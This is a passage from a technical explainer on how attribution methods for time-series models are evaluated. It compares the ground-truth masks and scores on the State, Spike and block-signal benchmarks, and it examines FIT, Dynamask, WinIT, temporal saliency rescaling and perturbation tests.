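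A separate question is which inputs led to the model's output at step 71. To answer it, a good attribution method should highlight many of the steps from 40 to 71, because the model needed their combined evidence. The highlighted stretch can reasonably begin at the onset, but the onset need not have the highest score.

Each value after the onset carries a little evidence of the change, so a network's activations can start to drift at once, although the drift is too small to see in a single series. Averaging hundreds of series removes most of the noise and makes the drift visible. This could explain how Mincu and colleagues' averaged presence curve jumps right at the onset even if the network usually takes several steps to change its output. A tester can separate the model's delay from the explanation's error by recording three time steps for each series: the planted onset, the step at which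 the model's output crosses a threshold, and the step at which the explanation does. The model's delay is the gap between the first two, and the explanation's error is the gap between the last two.

A model that sees the whole series has no detection delay, because it can use values from long after the change. The classifiers that Baer and colleagues trained, for example, read all 150 steps before giving an answer. Such a model still can't always locate the onset exactly. Onsets at steps 50 and 51 differ only in the expected value at step 50, and with a shift of 1, the value observed there points to the wrong onset 31% of the time. A classifier that only has to decide whether a change occurred also doesn't need to locate it.

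### Scoring the timing

Changepoint researchers usually count a detection as correct if it falls within a tolerance window, a set number of steps either side of the true changepoint. They can then compute precision, recall and their harmonic mean, the F1 score. The right width depends on the kind of detector. A window of five steps on either side is reasonable for a method that sees the whole series, but a real-time detector's detections would nearly always fall outside that window for a shift of 0.5, however well it worked.

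*CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated real-time detectors on two separate sets of series. The changes were in how each channel depends on its own earlier values and those of the other channels.

- To measure delay and accuracy, they generated 1,000 series of 400 steps for each dataset, with one change at a random step between 120 and 280. An alarm was correct if it came between 0 and 50 steps after the change. An earlier alarm was a false positive, and a later one was a miss.
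- To measure false alarms, they generated series of 10,000 steps with no change.

The second set is necessary because a detector that raises a false alarm every few thousand steps will rarely raise one in a 400-step series, and an alarm after the change is not false. Khamesi and colleagues define the delay as the average of the alarm step minus the change step, so a false alarm before the change would count as a negative delay and make the detector look faster. Xie and colleagues describe a measure that averages the delay only over cases with no alarm before the change.

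A wide window also makes guessing easier. A program that ignored the data and always raised its alarm at step 200 would be correct whenever the change fell between steps 150 and 200, which is 32% of the time, for an F1 score of 0.32. In Khamesi and colleagues' results, several established detectors did about as well as this program on some datasets, scoring 0.31 to 0.33 even with their best settings. The new detector, CHASM, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

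The same design would suit tests of explanations, because long series with no concept would show how often an explanation's curve crosses the threshold by chance.

### When people mark the changepoints

Most real series have no known onset, so researchers ask people to mark the changes. Van den Burg and Williams (2020) built the Turing Change Point Dataset this way in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*. The dataset has 37 real series, such as oil prices and airport passenger numbers, and five artificial ones that the annotators weren't told about. The series average 328 steps. Each was marked by five annotators from a group of eight data scientists and machine learning researchers. The annotators saw no dates, values or titles, so that they couldn't rely on their knowledge of history.

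Four of the artificial series contained a planted change, and five annotators looked for it in each, which gives 20 attempts. In 17, the annotator marked the change within three steps of the correct place. In the other three, the annotator saw no change, and two of those failures were on a series with periodic patterns. All five annotators correctly left the series without a change unmarked. So people usually placed a change accurately if they noticed it, although four series are very few to judge by.

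The annotators agreed closely across the whole dataset by van den Burg and Williams's measures. They scored each annotator against the other four, and the median F1 score was about 0.9 with a tolerance of five steps. The median was about 0.8 on covering, a stricter measure that compares the segments between changepoints.

The F1 score gives credit even for marking no changes, because the scoring counts step 1 as a changepoint that everyone has marked, to avoid dividing by zero. If four annotators mark the same single change and the fifth marks nothing, the fifth has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. For the same reason, a baseline that never reports a change averaged 0.645 on the real single-channel series, and no detection algorithm did significantly better with its default settings.

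Annotators disagree even when they know the data well. For *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026), eleven Mozilla engineers marked changes in 174 series of software speed measurements. Of the 5,781 changes they marked, 22% had no match from any other annotator within five points, and only 24% had a match from everyone who saw the series. The mean F1 score of one annotator against the rest was 0.76. Some engineers marked one or two changes per series on average and others as many as 14, so they seem to have disagreed largely about how small a change is worth marking. Besbes and colleagues consider the labels good enough for comparing detectors, partly because agreement was lower on the series the engineers rated as harder.

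Another option is to take the date from a documented event. Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection*, did this for seven series, most of them from the Turing dataset, and accepted detections within three points of the event. One series has only 21 yearly values, so this seven-point window covers a third of it. For passenger counts at New York's LaGuardia Airport, they treated the attacks of September 2001 as the only correct changepoint. Of the five people who annotated that series for van den Burg and Williams, four largely agreed on several changes and one saw none.

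## One dataset, two definitions of the correct answer

Researchers working with the same data have also disagreed about whether to use a narrow mask or a wide one, the choice that changed the scores in the ten-step example. In State, an often reused artificial dataset, a hidden condition switches back and forth and decides which channel sets the label. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) marked that channel as important only at the steps where the condition switches. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) rebuilt the data and marked the channel at every step. Integrated gradients did little better than guessing in the 2020 evaluation and came a close second in the 2021 one.

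### Generating the State data

The data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces visible values that depend on the current state. There are two states, here called A and B, and three channels, x₀, x₁ and x₂. At each step, the generator:

1. draws the state, with probabilities that depend on the previous state;
2. draws the three values from normal distributions with variance 0.8, whose means are (0.1, 1.6, 0.5) in state A and (−0.1, −0.4, −1.5) in state B;
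3. takes x₁ in state A or x₂ in state B and converts it to a probability, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ);
4. sets the label to 1 with that probability.

The network sees the three channels but not the state, and has to predict the label at every step. Channel x₀ never sets the label. The two masks for a short stretch with one switch look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
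| Hidden state | B | B | B | A | A | A |
| Onset mask (2020) | – | – | – | x₁ | – | – |
| Whole-segment mask (2021) | x₂ | x₂ | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |

Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that exactly one channel sets the label at any step, so exactly one input per step is important. Tonekaboni and colleagues wanted to find the observations that make a prediction shift, so the steps between switches matter less for their purpose.

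### FIT rewards inputs that move the prediction

Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed a method called FIT, for Feature Importance in Time. Its score for a channel i at step t is a difference of two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

FIT(i, t) = KL(p(y | all values to t) ‖ p(y | all values to t − 1)) − KL(p(y | all values to t) ‖ p(y | all values to t − 1, and xᵢ at t))

The first term measures how far the new observations moved the prediction. The second measures how much of that movement remains unexplained if only channel i is known at step t. A separate generator network fills in plausible values for the other channels.

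Suppose the predicted probability of label 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.8 at a switch. Revealing x₁ alone would take it to 0.7, and revealing x₂ alone would take it to 0.3. The first term is 0.83 for both channels. The second term, the unexplained part, is 0.03 for x₁ and 0.53 for x₂, so the scores are 0.81 and 0.30. If the prediction then moves only from 0.80 to 0.82 at the next step, the first term is 0.001. No channel can score more than that, because the second term is never negative. FIT therefore gives low scores while the prediction is steady, even to the channel that sets the label, which suits the onset mask.

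### Dynamask looks for the inputs that preserve the predictions

Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, fits a table of values between 0 and 1 to each series, one value m per input. An input with m = 1 keeps its value. Otherwise Dynamask replaces it with a weighted average of nearby values in the same channel, and a lower m gives a wider average. An optimiser then adjusts the table to minimise

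error + λₐ × size penalty + λ_c × jump penalty

The error measures how much the network's predictions on the blurred series differ from its original predictions, summed over all steps. The size penalty pushes a chosen fraction a of the table towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The jump penalty adds up the changes in m between neighbouring steps.

Several of these choices suit the whole-segment mask. The error covers every prediction, so an input can matter at a step where nothing changes. The jump penalty favours highlighting one channel for a whole stretch. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried only values of a between 0.15 and 0.35, and the correct share is 1/3, so Dynamask couldn't highlight much more than it should. The competing methods had no such limit.

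The paper's stated rule is to keep the smallest table whose error is below 90% of the error with no blurring. No table can meet that threshold, because the error is measured by cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two predictions are identical, as they are with no blurring. The rule used in the experiments was probably slightly different.

### The results side by side

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023) later tested all three methods on State in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, which introduces another method, WinIT. They almost certainly used the onset mask, because several methods had AUPRCs near 0.02, and even random scores would get about 0.33 under the whole-segment mask.

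| | Onset mask: AUROC (Tonekaboni and colleagues) | Onset mask: AUPRC (Leung and colleagues) | Whole-segment mask: AUROC (Crabbé and van der Schaar) | Whole-segment mask: AUPRC (Crabbé and van der Schaar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.798 | 0.230 | at most 0.85 | at most 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.565 | 0.022 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Dynamask | – | 0.278 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

FIT's AUROC may not have fallen at all between the 2020 and 2021 experiments. It lost its lead because integrated gradients gained so much.

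Dynamask leads integrated gradients by only 0.02, and the choice of blur can make a bigger difference than that. In a separate check on 100 series, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared three ways of blurring and got AUROCs of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.86.

They put more weight on two other measures, the area under the precision curve (AUP) and the area under the recall curve (AUR). These average precision and recall over all thresholds from 0 to 1, after rescaling each method's scores to that range, so they depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. If an explanation ranks every marked input first but gives most of them a score of 0.2, its AUR is only about 0.2. Dynamask's size penalty pushes scores towards 0 or 1, which helps on both measures. Dynamask had an AUP of 0.88, against 0.56 for integrated gradients, though integrated gradients had the higher AUR (0.78 against 0.70).

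### The printed transition probabilities don't fit the scores

Both papers print the same transition matrix for State:

| | Next state A | Next state B |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| From B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two rows are identical, so the next state doesn't depend on the current one. State A would last 1.1 steps on average, so it would appear as isolated blips instead of stretches separated by changepoints. The state would change at 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of steps. The onset mask marks one channel in three at those steps, which is 6% of all inputs, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.06.

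But the weakest methods in Tonekaboni and colleagues' results have AUPRCs of only 0.02 to 0.03. If that were so, these methods would all have to be much worse than chance by AUPRC, even though integrated gradients is slightly better than chance by AUROC. More likely, the state changed at 6% to 9% of steps, so a typical stretch between changes lasted 11 to 17 steps.

*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prints the same matrix but describes the transitions as varying over time, which a single fixed matrix can't represent. The README for Tonekaboni and colleagues' released code, *time series explainability*, names the data-generation script and gives a default of 1,000 series of 100 steps, but doesn't list the transition probabilities. Anyone who rebuilds State from the printed matrix will probably get data with far more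 frequent changes than the original.

### How much of the reversal the mask explains

The change of mask should have lowered the score of integrated gradients by much less than the published gap. Take a series of 200 steps, which has 600 inputs, and suppose the state changes 13 times. The whole-segment mask marks 200 inputs and the onset mask marks 13 of those. If integrated gradients treats the change steps like any others, its AUROC of 0.91 under the whole-segment mask implies that each of the 13 inputs should outrank the 400 irrelevant ones 91% of the time and the other 187 label-setting ones half the time:

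(400 × 0.91 + 187 × 0.5) / 587 = 0.78

Tonekaboni and colleagues reported 0.565. So the mask accounts for a drop from 0.91 to about 0.78, and something else accounts for the rest.

Integrated gradients may do especially badly right after a change, when the network has seen little of the new state. The experiments also differed in other ways. Each group trained its own network. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a GRU, a recurrent design similar to an LSTM, with 200 units, and repeated the experiment five times. Integrated gradients also needs a single output to explain, but the network makes 200 predictions per series, so researchers must choose one prediction or combine several. Explaining the last prediction will concentrate credit on late steps, while summing credit over all predictions will spread it across the series. A difference of this kind could easily produce the remaining gap. Leung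 and colleagues also found integrated gradients close to chance, so the low score is not limited to one study.

The same calculation lowers Dynamask's 0.93 to 0.79, about level with FIT's 0.798. In Leung and colleagues' test, Dynamask scored slightly higher than FIT under the onset mask. Its AUPRC of 0.278 is also too high for a method that only finds the right channel. A perfect whole-segment explanation that treated all steps alike would have an AUPRC of around 0.07, because only about 7% of its top 200 inputs would be at changes. Dynamask must therefore have given extra weight to the change steps, which is plausible because averaging neighbouring values distorts a series most where the state changes. The reversal is therefore mainly due to integrated gradients, and the data don't support a general rule that each method scores best under its inventors' mask.

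### What an optimal predictor would use

Both masks are statements about the data. Neither describes what a good model does, because the model doesn't know the state and has to infer it. Its best prediction is a weighted mixture:

P(label = 1) = P(A) × s(x₁) + P(B) × s(x₂)

To find P(A), suppose for now that both states are equally likely beforehand, and ignore the tiny covariances of 0.01 between some channels. For normal distributions with equal variance σ², each channel adds (μ_A − μ_B)x/σ² − (μ_A² − μ_B²)/(2σ²) to the log odds of state A. The difference between the means is 0.2 for x₀ and 2 for each of the other channels. Dividing by 0.8 and adding up the constants gives

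ln(P(A)/P(B)) = 0.25x₀ + 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 0.25

So the best prediction uses x₁ and x₂ equally to infer the state, at every step and in both states. Even x₀ helps a little. A model can identify the state from a single step about 94% of the time using all three channels, compared with 87% using x₁ alone. Training a network for accuracy therefore favors using both x₁ and x₂.

Consider the values (0, 0.6, −0.5) at a step where the true state is A. The log odds are 1.5 − 1.25 − 0.25 = 0, so each state has probability 0.5. The prediction is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.51. Near these values, the prediction rises at a rate of 0.28 per unit of x₁ and 0.29 per unit of x₂. The whole-segment mask marks x₁ and counts x₂ as irrelevant. The onset mask marks x₁ if the state has just changed and nothing otherwise.

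Most steps are less ambiguous. At the average values for state A, (0.1, 1.6, 0.5), the model assigns 99% probability to that state, and the prediction is almost 30 times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, so a gradient method would support the whole-segment mask. But the model still relies on x₂ to rule out state B, since lowering x₂ to −1.5, its average in state B, would reduce the prediction from 0.83 to 0.51. Only a large change in x₂ reveals this, so a gradient method and an occlusion method could give different answers and both be faithful.

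Earlier steps matter too if the states persist. Suppose a stretch lasts 15 steps on average and the previous step is known to have been in state B, which subtracts about 2.6 from the model's log odds of A. If the state now switches to A and the ambiguous values above appear, the model gives A a probability of only 7%, and its prediction depends more than four times as strongly on x₂ as on x₁. Both masks mark x₁ alone at this step. The printed transition matrix would have a similar effect because it makes B nine times as common as A, which changes the constant from −0.25 to −2.45.

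A faithful explanation of an excellent model would therefore lose points under either mask. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid the problem in a separate experiment with hand-written models, where they know exactly which inputs each model uses.

### A single spike, and a spike with a delay

Tonekaboni and colleagues also made a simpler dataset, Spike, which Leung and colleagues describe as three random channels with occasional spikes. The label is 0 until the first channel spikes, then 1 for the rest of the series. The only input that counts as correct is the spike that switches the label, so nobody has to choose between marking the onset and marking the whole segment.

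Leung and colleagues added a version called Delayed-Spike, in which the label switches some time after the spike. The table gives their AUPRCs and the average rank of the correct input, where 1 is best.

| | Spike: AUPRC | Spike: rank | Delayed-Spike: AUPRC | Delayed-Spike: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 3.0 | 0.421 | 3.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 1.2 | 0.883 | 1.3 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 167.6 |
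| Dynamask | 0.503 | 1.0 | 0.502 | 1.1 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

(DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activations with those for a baseline input and passes the differences back to the inputs.)

Most methods rank the spike at or near the top on the original data. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021), an earlier version of the same paper, explains that with one correct input and no ties, the evaluation scores depend only on that input's rank. A correct input ranked first should then have an AUPRC of 1. Dynamask has an average rank of 1.0 but an AUPRC of 0.503, which suggests a large tie for first place. Exact ties are easy to produce because Dynamask cuts its values off at 0 and 1. If the spike shares the top score with k − 1 other inputs and the precision-recall curve is drawn with straight lines, the area is (1 + 1/k)/2. An area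 of 0.503 corresponds to a tie of roughly 140 to 200 inputs, so Dynamask may have hardly located the spike in this test.

FIT's performance collapses on Delayed-Spike because of how its formula assigns credit. The prediction doesn't change when the spike arrives, so the formula's first term is close to zero and the spike gets no credit. Once the prediction changes, FIT can only credit values at that later step. The delay between the spike and the change in the prediction is part of the labelling rule, unlike the detection delay that comes from noise.

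WinIT scores a time step by hiding a channel twice, once starting at that step and once starting at the next, and comparing the effects on the prediction. If the spike is at step 40 and the prediction changes at step 42, hiding the channel from step 40 to step 42 removes the spike and changes the prediction a lot. Hiding it from step 41 to step 42 leaves the spike visible and doesn't change the prediction. Step 40's score is the difference between these two effects, so it is large. For step 39 both versions hide the spike, and for step 41 neither does, so their scores are close to zero. WinIT then averages the scores over the predictions within a window, which was ten steps here, so a spike whose effect came later than that would get no credit.

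WinIT's near-perfect results on the spike data didn't carry over to State, where the evidence is spread across several channels and steps. Its AUPRC on State was 0.260, between FIT's 0.230 and Dynamask's 0.278.

### Switch-Feature and later copies of State

Switch-Feature, the last of Tonekaboni and colleagues' artificial datasets, has three states and three channels, and a different channel sets the label in each state. In Liu and colleagues' version, each series has 100 steps, the values follow smooth random curves around the state's means, and the state has a 0.95 probability of staying the same at each step. An onset mask would mark about 1.7% of inputs. The weakest methods in the 2020 results have AUPRCs of 0.03 to 0.04, which is consistent with the printed matrix because a weak method can still be better than chance. The states' means are only 1.0 to 1.4 apart, compared with 2.8 in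 State, so inferring the state from one step is probably even harder and combining channels even more useful.

Liu and colleagues tested their own method, ContraLSP, on State and Switch-Feature. Like Dynamask, it learns a table of which inputs to keep, but it replaces the others with learned values that resemble a contrasting group of series. For State, Liu and colleagues must have marked far more inputs as correct than just the changes, most likely the label-setting channel at every step. The paper's description of the correct inputs, as those that cause the predicted label to change, sounds like an onset mask, but the reported mask entropy is too high for one. Each marked input adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, to this measure, and one method has a total of about 34,000, which requires at least 49,000 marked inputs. An onset mask would mark only 36,000, even with all 1,000 series and changes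 at 18% of steps.

If so, their results on State should resemble Crabbé and van der Schaar's, but they mostly don't:

| | AUP, 2021 | AUP, 2024 | AUR, 2021 | AUR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| ContraLSP | – | 0.90 | – | 0.81 |

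The rescaling of scores could explain the difference for integrated gradients. The method's raw scores can be negative, and if a researcher shifts them so that the lowest becomes 0, inputs with no importance end up in the middle of the range. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that integrated gradients put 87% of inputs above 0.5, which fits this explanation. Taking absolute values first would leave most inputs near 0, giving high precision and low recall, as in the 2024 results.

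Dynamask's AUP of 0.36 is close to the 0.33 a method would get by highlighting everything. Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods with the settings in their published code, but chose ContraLSP's settings by comparing AUP and AUR on the same kind of data. ContraLSP's scores depend heavily on these settings. Its AUP on State was 0.52 with a weak penalty on the number of highlighted inputs, and its AUR fell below 0.1 with some stronger penalties. Nobody can tune a method this way on real data, which has no mask to compare with, so the comparison probably overstates ContraLSP's advantage.

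Researchers can also get State from the time_interpret library, whose *Datasets* documentation page lists it as HMM. The page credits the Dynamask paper, and that credit suggests the library uses the whole-segment mask. But the page doesn't describe the mask or the transition probabilities, so users would have to check both in the code before comparing a new score with published ones.

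## Blocks of signal placed in time and across channels

In State, at most one channel per step counts as important. Ismail and colleagues planted much larger signals to test whether attribution methods find both the right steps and the right channels within them. A model may need only a tiny part of a signal this large.

### Ten layouts on seven backgrounds

Each series is a grid of 50 channels by 50 steps, with 2,500 cells that each hold one channel's value at one step. The generator fills the grid with a background process. In most layouts, it then adds 1 to every cell in a chosen block for the positive class and subtracts 1 for the negative class. The mask marks the block. The first four rows of the table each come in two versions, one with the block in a fixed place and one where it moves between series, so there are ten layouts in all.

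| Layout | Where the signal is | Share of cells marked |
|---|---|---|
| Middle box | A rectangle of channels and steps | Over 35% |
| Small middle box | A smaller rectangle | Under 10% |
| Rare time | Most channels, for a few steps | Under 5% |
| Rare feature | A few channels, for most steps | Under 5% |
| Positional time | Each class has its own steps, and the channels vary | – |
| Positional feature | Each class has its own channels, and the steps vary | – |

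In the positional layouts, the class depends on where the block is, not on its sign. The mask is easy to dispute here because it marks only the window that contains the signal. If the block comes early in one class and late in the other, an empty late window is also evidence for the first class, so a good model uses both windows.

The seven backgrounds are plain Gaussian noise, two kinds of noisy oscillation, two autoregressive processes (in which each value depends on the one before), a non-linear autoregressive process and a Gaussian process mixture. Combining each of the ten layouts with each background gives the 70 datasets.

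Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM, an LSTM variant that attends to several steps at once, a temporal convolutional network (TCN, which slides filters along the time axis), and a transformer. They compared ten attribution methods with a random baseline and reported results for models with over 95% accuracy.

### Masking cells and scoring the explanation

The test of an explanation has four steps:

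1. Rank the cells by attribution score.
2. Select the top cells that together hold a share d of the total score.
3. Replace the selected cells with draws from the original background distribution.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on the altered series, and repeat for d = 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%.

At each level of d, Ismail and colleagues also compare the selected cells with the mask, weighting every cell by its attribution score:

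precision = score on selected marked cells / score on all selected cells

recall = score on selected marked cells / score on all marked cells

Suppose six cells have scores of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the mask marks the first, third and fifth. At d = 70%, the test selects the first two. Weighted precision is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71, and weighted recall is 0.50/0.65, or 0.77. Counting each cell equally would give a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3.

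Because of the weighting, a perfect explanation and a random one can get about the same recall. If an explanation puts its entire score on marked cells, selecting 40% of the total score also selects 40% of the score on marked cells, so recall is 0.4. If the scores are unrelated to the mask, recall at that level is also about 0.4. The paper computes its curves over the levels of masking, and if the area under the recall curve (AUR) is an average over d, both explanations get about 0.5. Precision does distinguish them, because the perfect explanation gets 1 and the random one gets the share of cells that are marked.

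### The right steps but the wrong channels

Ismail and colleagues found that most combinations of network and method failed to reliably identify the important cells. The methods often found the right steps but gave high scores to almost every channel at those steps. For channels alone, recall was very high and precision was very low.

They call the mathematical cause of this an open question. Part of the answer may be that a recurrent network first multiplies all the channels at a step by the same weight matrix. The gradient for channel i at step t is then the product of that channel's fixed weights and a factor that all the channels share at that step. When the shared factor is large, every channel's score tends to rise. This would fit their finding that an ordinary convolutional network that read the grid as an image gave much cleaner explanations than the TCN. A TCN also gave clean explanations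 for handwritten digits when they flattened each digit into one channel of 784 steps, but not when they used two channels of 392 steps.

Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the method. For the LSTM, the accuracy curves for real and random explanations did not clearly differ. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, produced the steepest drops in accuracy for the TCN on all datasets.

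However, the methods with the steepest drops usually matched the mask worst, with the lowest precision and recall. One possible reason is that the test selects cells by their share of the score. If an explanation spreads its score evenly, 30% of the score covers 750 cells, whereas an explanation with a few very high scores might reach 30% with 20 cells. The diffuse explanation can then cause a steeper drop simply because the test erases more of the series.

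The paper shows most of these results as plots but gives numbers for the TCN on two layouts. The accuracy column is the area under the accuracy curve as masking increases, and lower is better.

| | Middle box: AUPRC | Middle box: AUR | Middle box: accuracy | Moving box: AUPRC | Moving box: AUR | Moving box: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.457 | 64.9 | 0.225 | 0.394 | 95.4 |
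| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.451 | 64.0 | 0.241 | 0.395 | 92.9 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.471 | 62.2 | 0.335 | 0.456 | 84.0 |

(DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines.)

The table leaves out the chance level, which makes these AUPRCs hard to interpret. If both columns refer to the full-size boxes, as their names suggest, the mask covers over 35% of the cells and a random explanation would score at least 0.35. Only the rescaled gradient on the middle box scores above that. If the results also include the small boxes, the chance level is lower and the methods look better.

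### Temporal saliency rescaling

The last row of the table uses a remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR). It works on top of any attribution method and scores steps and channels separately:

1. Set all channels at step t to zero, recompute the whole explanation, and add up the absolute changes in its scores. The sum is the relevance of step t.
2. For each step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel to zero, recompute the explanation and add up the changes again. The sum is the relevance of that channel.
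3. Multiply the two to get the cell's final score.

TSR raised the gradient's AUPRC by 0.07 on the middle box and 0.11 on the moving box. It visibly improved the explanations from most other methods, but not those from SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients that adds noise to the input). TSR is slow. If every step passes the threshold, it computes 50 + 2,500 = 2,550 explanations for a 50-by-50 series instead of one. A faster version computes one relevance per step and one per channel, which takes 100 explanations.

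The faster version multiplies step scores by channel scores, so it can describe only rectangular patterns. That suits this benchmark, where the planted signals are mostly rectangles. But in State, the first channel could matter only in the first half of a series and the second channel only in the second half. Both channels and both halves would then be equally relevant, so the product would give all four combinations the same score, although two of them are irrelevant. The main version may have the same problem, because its printed algorithm describes zeroing a channel at one step, but the accompanying formula zeroes it at every step.

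### How few cells a model needs

Suppose the background is Gaussian noise with variance one. A model that averages k marked cells gets a value of +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus noise with standard deviation 1/√k. Its accuracy is then Φ(√k):

| Cells used (k) | 1 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |

Three cells are enough to exceed 95% accuracy, the level Ismail and colleagues required. A middle box of 30 channels by 30 steps has 900 cells. A model that used nine of them would be almost perfect, yet a faithful explanation of it would have a recall of only 1% if each marked cell counted equally. Weighted recall avoids this penalty because a faithful explanation gives zero to the cells the model ignores, so they don't count as missed. But it also doesn't penalize an unfaithful explanation for giving zero to cells the model does use.

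A trained network won't necessarily use so few cells. All the cells in a fixed block are equally informative, so training tends to increase their weights together, at least in a linear model. But accuracy doesn't show whether this has happened.

The masking step is meant to answer this objection by testing which cells the model needs, but it only partly succeeds. If accuracy falls after masking, the model depended on something that the masking removed. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can stay the same for two reasons, either because the explanation chose the wrong cells or because the remaining cells were enough for the model. With large blocks, the second reason will usually apply. If a model averages all 900 cells and 90% of them are replaced with noise, the average signal falls to 0.1, but the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so the accuracy is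 Φ(3), still 99.9%. The accuracy areas of over 90 for the moving box fit this pattern. A model that stayed at 100% until d = 90% and then fell linearly to 50% at d = 100% would have an area of 97.5.

With masking, the correct answer is still the designer's block, so precision and recall compare the selected cells with that block, whether or not the model needed those cells.

Even when the tester draws replacement values from the background, the altered series differ from the training data, which contain no half-erased blocks. In the autoregressive backgrounds, the replacements may also differ too much from neighbouring values. In one of these backgrounds, each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus fresh noise with variance one, so neighbouring values typically differ by about 1. A replacement drawn without regard to its neighbours typically differs from them by about 3.

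The same background also changes which cells are informative. A model can cancel most of the noise by subtracting 0.9 times the previous value from each value. At the first step of the block, the result contains the full signal of 1. Inside the block only 0.1 is left, because the previous value contains the signal too, and just after the block the result is −0.9. The evidence is therefore concentrated at the two changepoints. For a block of 30 steps, they supply 86% of it. The best linear classifier gives these weights to one channel's values:

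| Step | Just before the block | First in block | Inside | Last in block | Just after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.90 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A faithful explanation of this classifier would highlight four steps, two of them outside the mask, and assign almost no importance to the other 28 steps in the block. The networks in the benchmark may not have learned this solution, but a mask that covers the whole block would penalise them if they had.

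### Turbé and colleagues' sine waves

*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) raised two objections to the benchmark. The classes can differ in something as simple as the mean of a block, so a model needn't learn how values depend on each other over time. Scoring against the mask also assumes that the model uses all of the planted signal and nothing else.

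Their own dataset has six channels and 500 steps, each lasting 2 milliseconds. Every channel contains a slow sine wave. The generator picks two channels at random and adds to each a faster wave that starts at a random step, lasts 100 steps, and has a frequency between 10 and 50 hertz. Each of the other four channels gets a square wave with probability 0.5, as a distraction. The label is 1 if the two added frequencies sum to at least 60 hertz.

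With this design, a model needs both channels to do well. Knowing one frequency allows a correct guess 75% of the time, and the three networks in the study reached 93% to 96%. But a model could still measure a wave's frequency from only part of the wave, since a 50-hertz wave repeats ten times in 100 steps. Turbé and colleagues therefore score explanations with a perturbation test.

In each training batch, they prepare the networks for this test by replacing a random fraction of the series, between 0 and 80%, with Gaussian noise in blocks of one to seven steps. During the test, they replace the cells that an explanation ranks highest with the same kind of noise. They conclude that a drop in the model's score can't be due to unfamiliar data, which is probably too strong. When the test follows a perfect explanation, it erases an entire 100-step wave and leaves the rest of the series intact,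 and random short blocks will almost never do that in training. Corrupted training can also change what the model learns, since losing part of a wave so often favors using all of it. The results may then be less informative about a model trained in the ordinary way.

With S as the model's probability for the class, the normalised drop is

(S before − S after) / S before

The first metric is the area under the curve of this drop as the tester corrupts more cells, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The second combines that area with the area when the tester starts with the lowest-scoring cells, where a small drop is better. Turbé and colleagues call the second metric a harmonic mean, but the printed formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so the metric's maximum is 0.5. The table gives the first metric on the synthetic data.

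| | LSTM (reads both directions) | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first on all three networks. It also led on two real datasets, except with the convolutional network on heart recordings. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, did about as badly as random scores, probably because it had to estimate 3,000 values from a limited sample.

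This test separated the methods much more clearly than Ismail and colleagues' test did, but the network still had a large effect. Integrated gradients scored 0.480 with one network and 0.929 with another, a bigger difference than the one between it and most other methods on any one network.

The highest values need careful interpretation, because a two-class model that has lost all its information should give each class a probability near 0.5, a drop of about half. An area of 0.943 means the probability usually fell almost to zero, so the model confidently switched to the other class. This can happen because the test corrupts only cells with positive scores and leaves the evidence for the other class in place.

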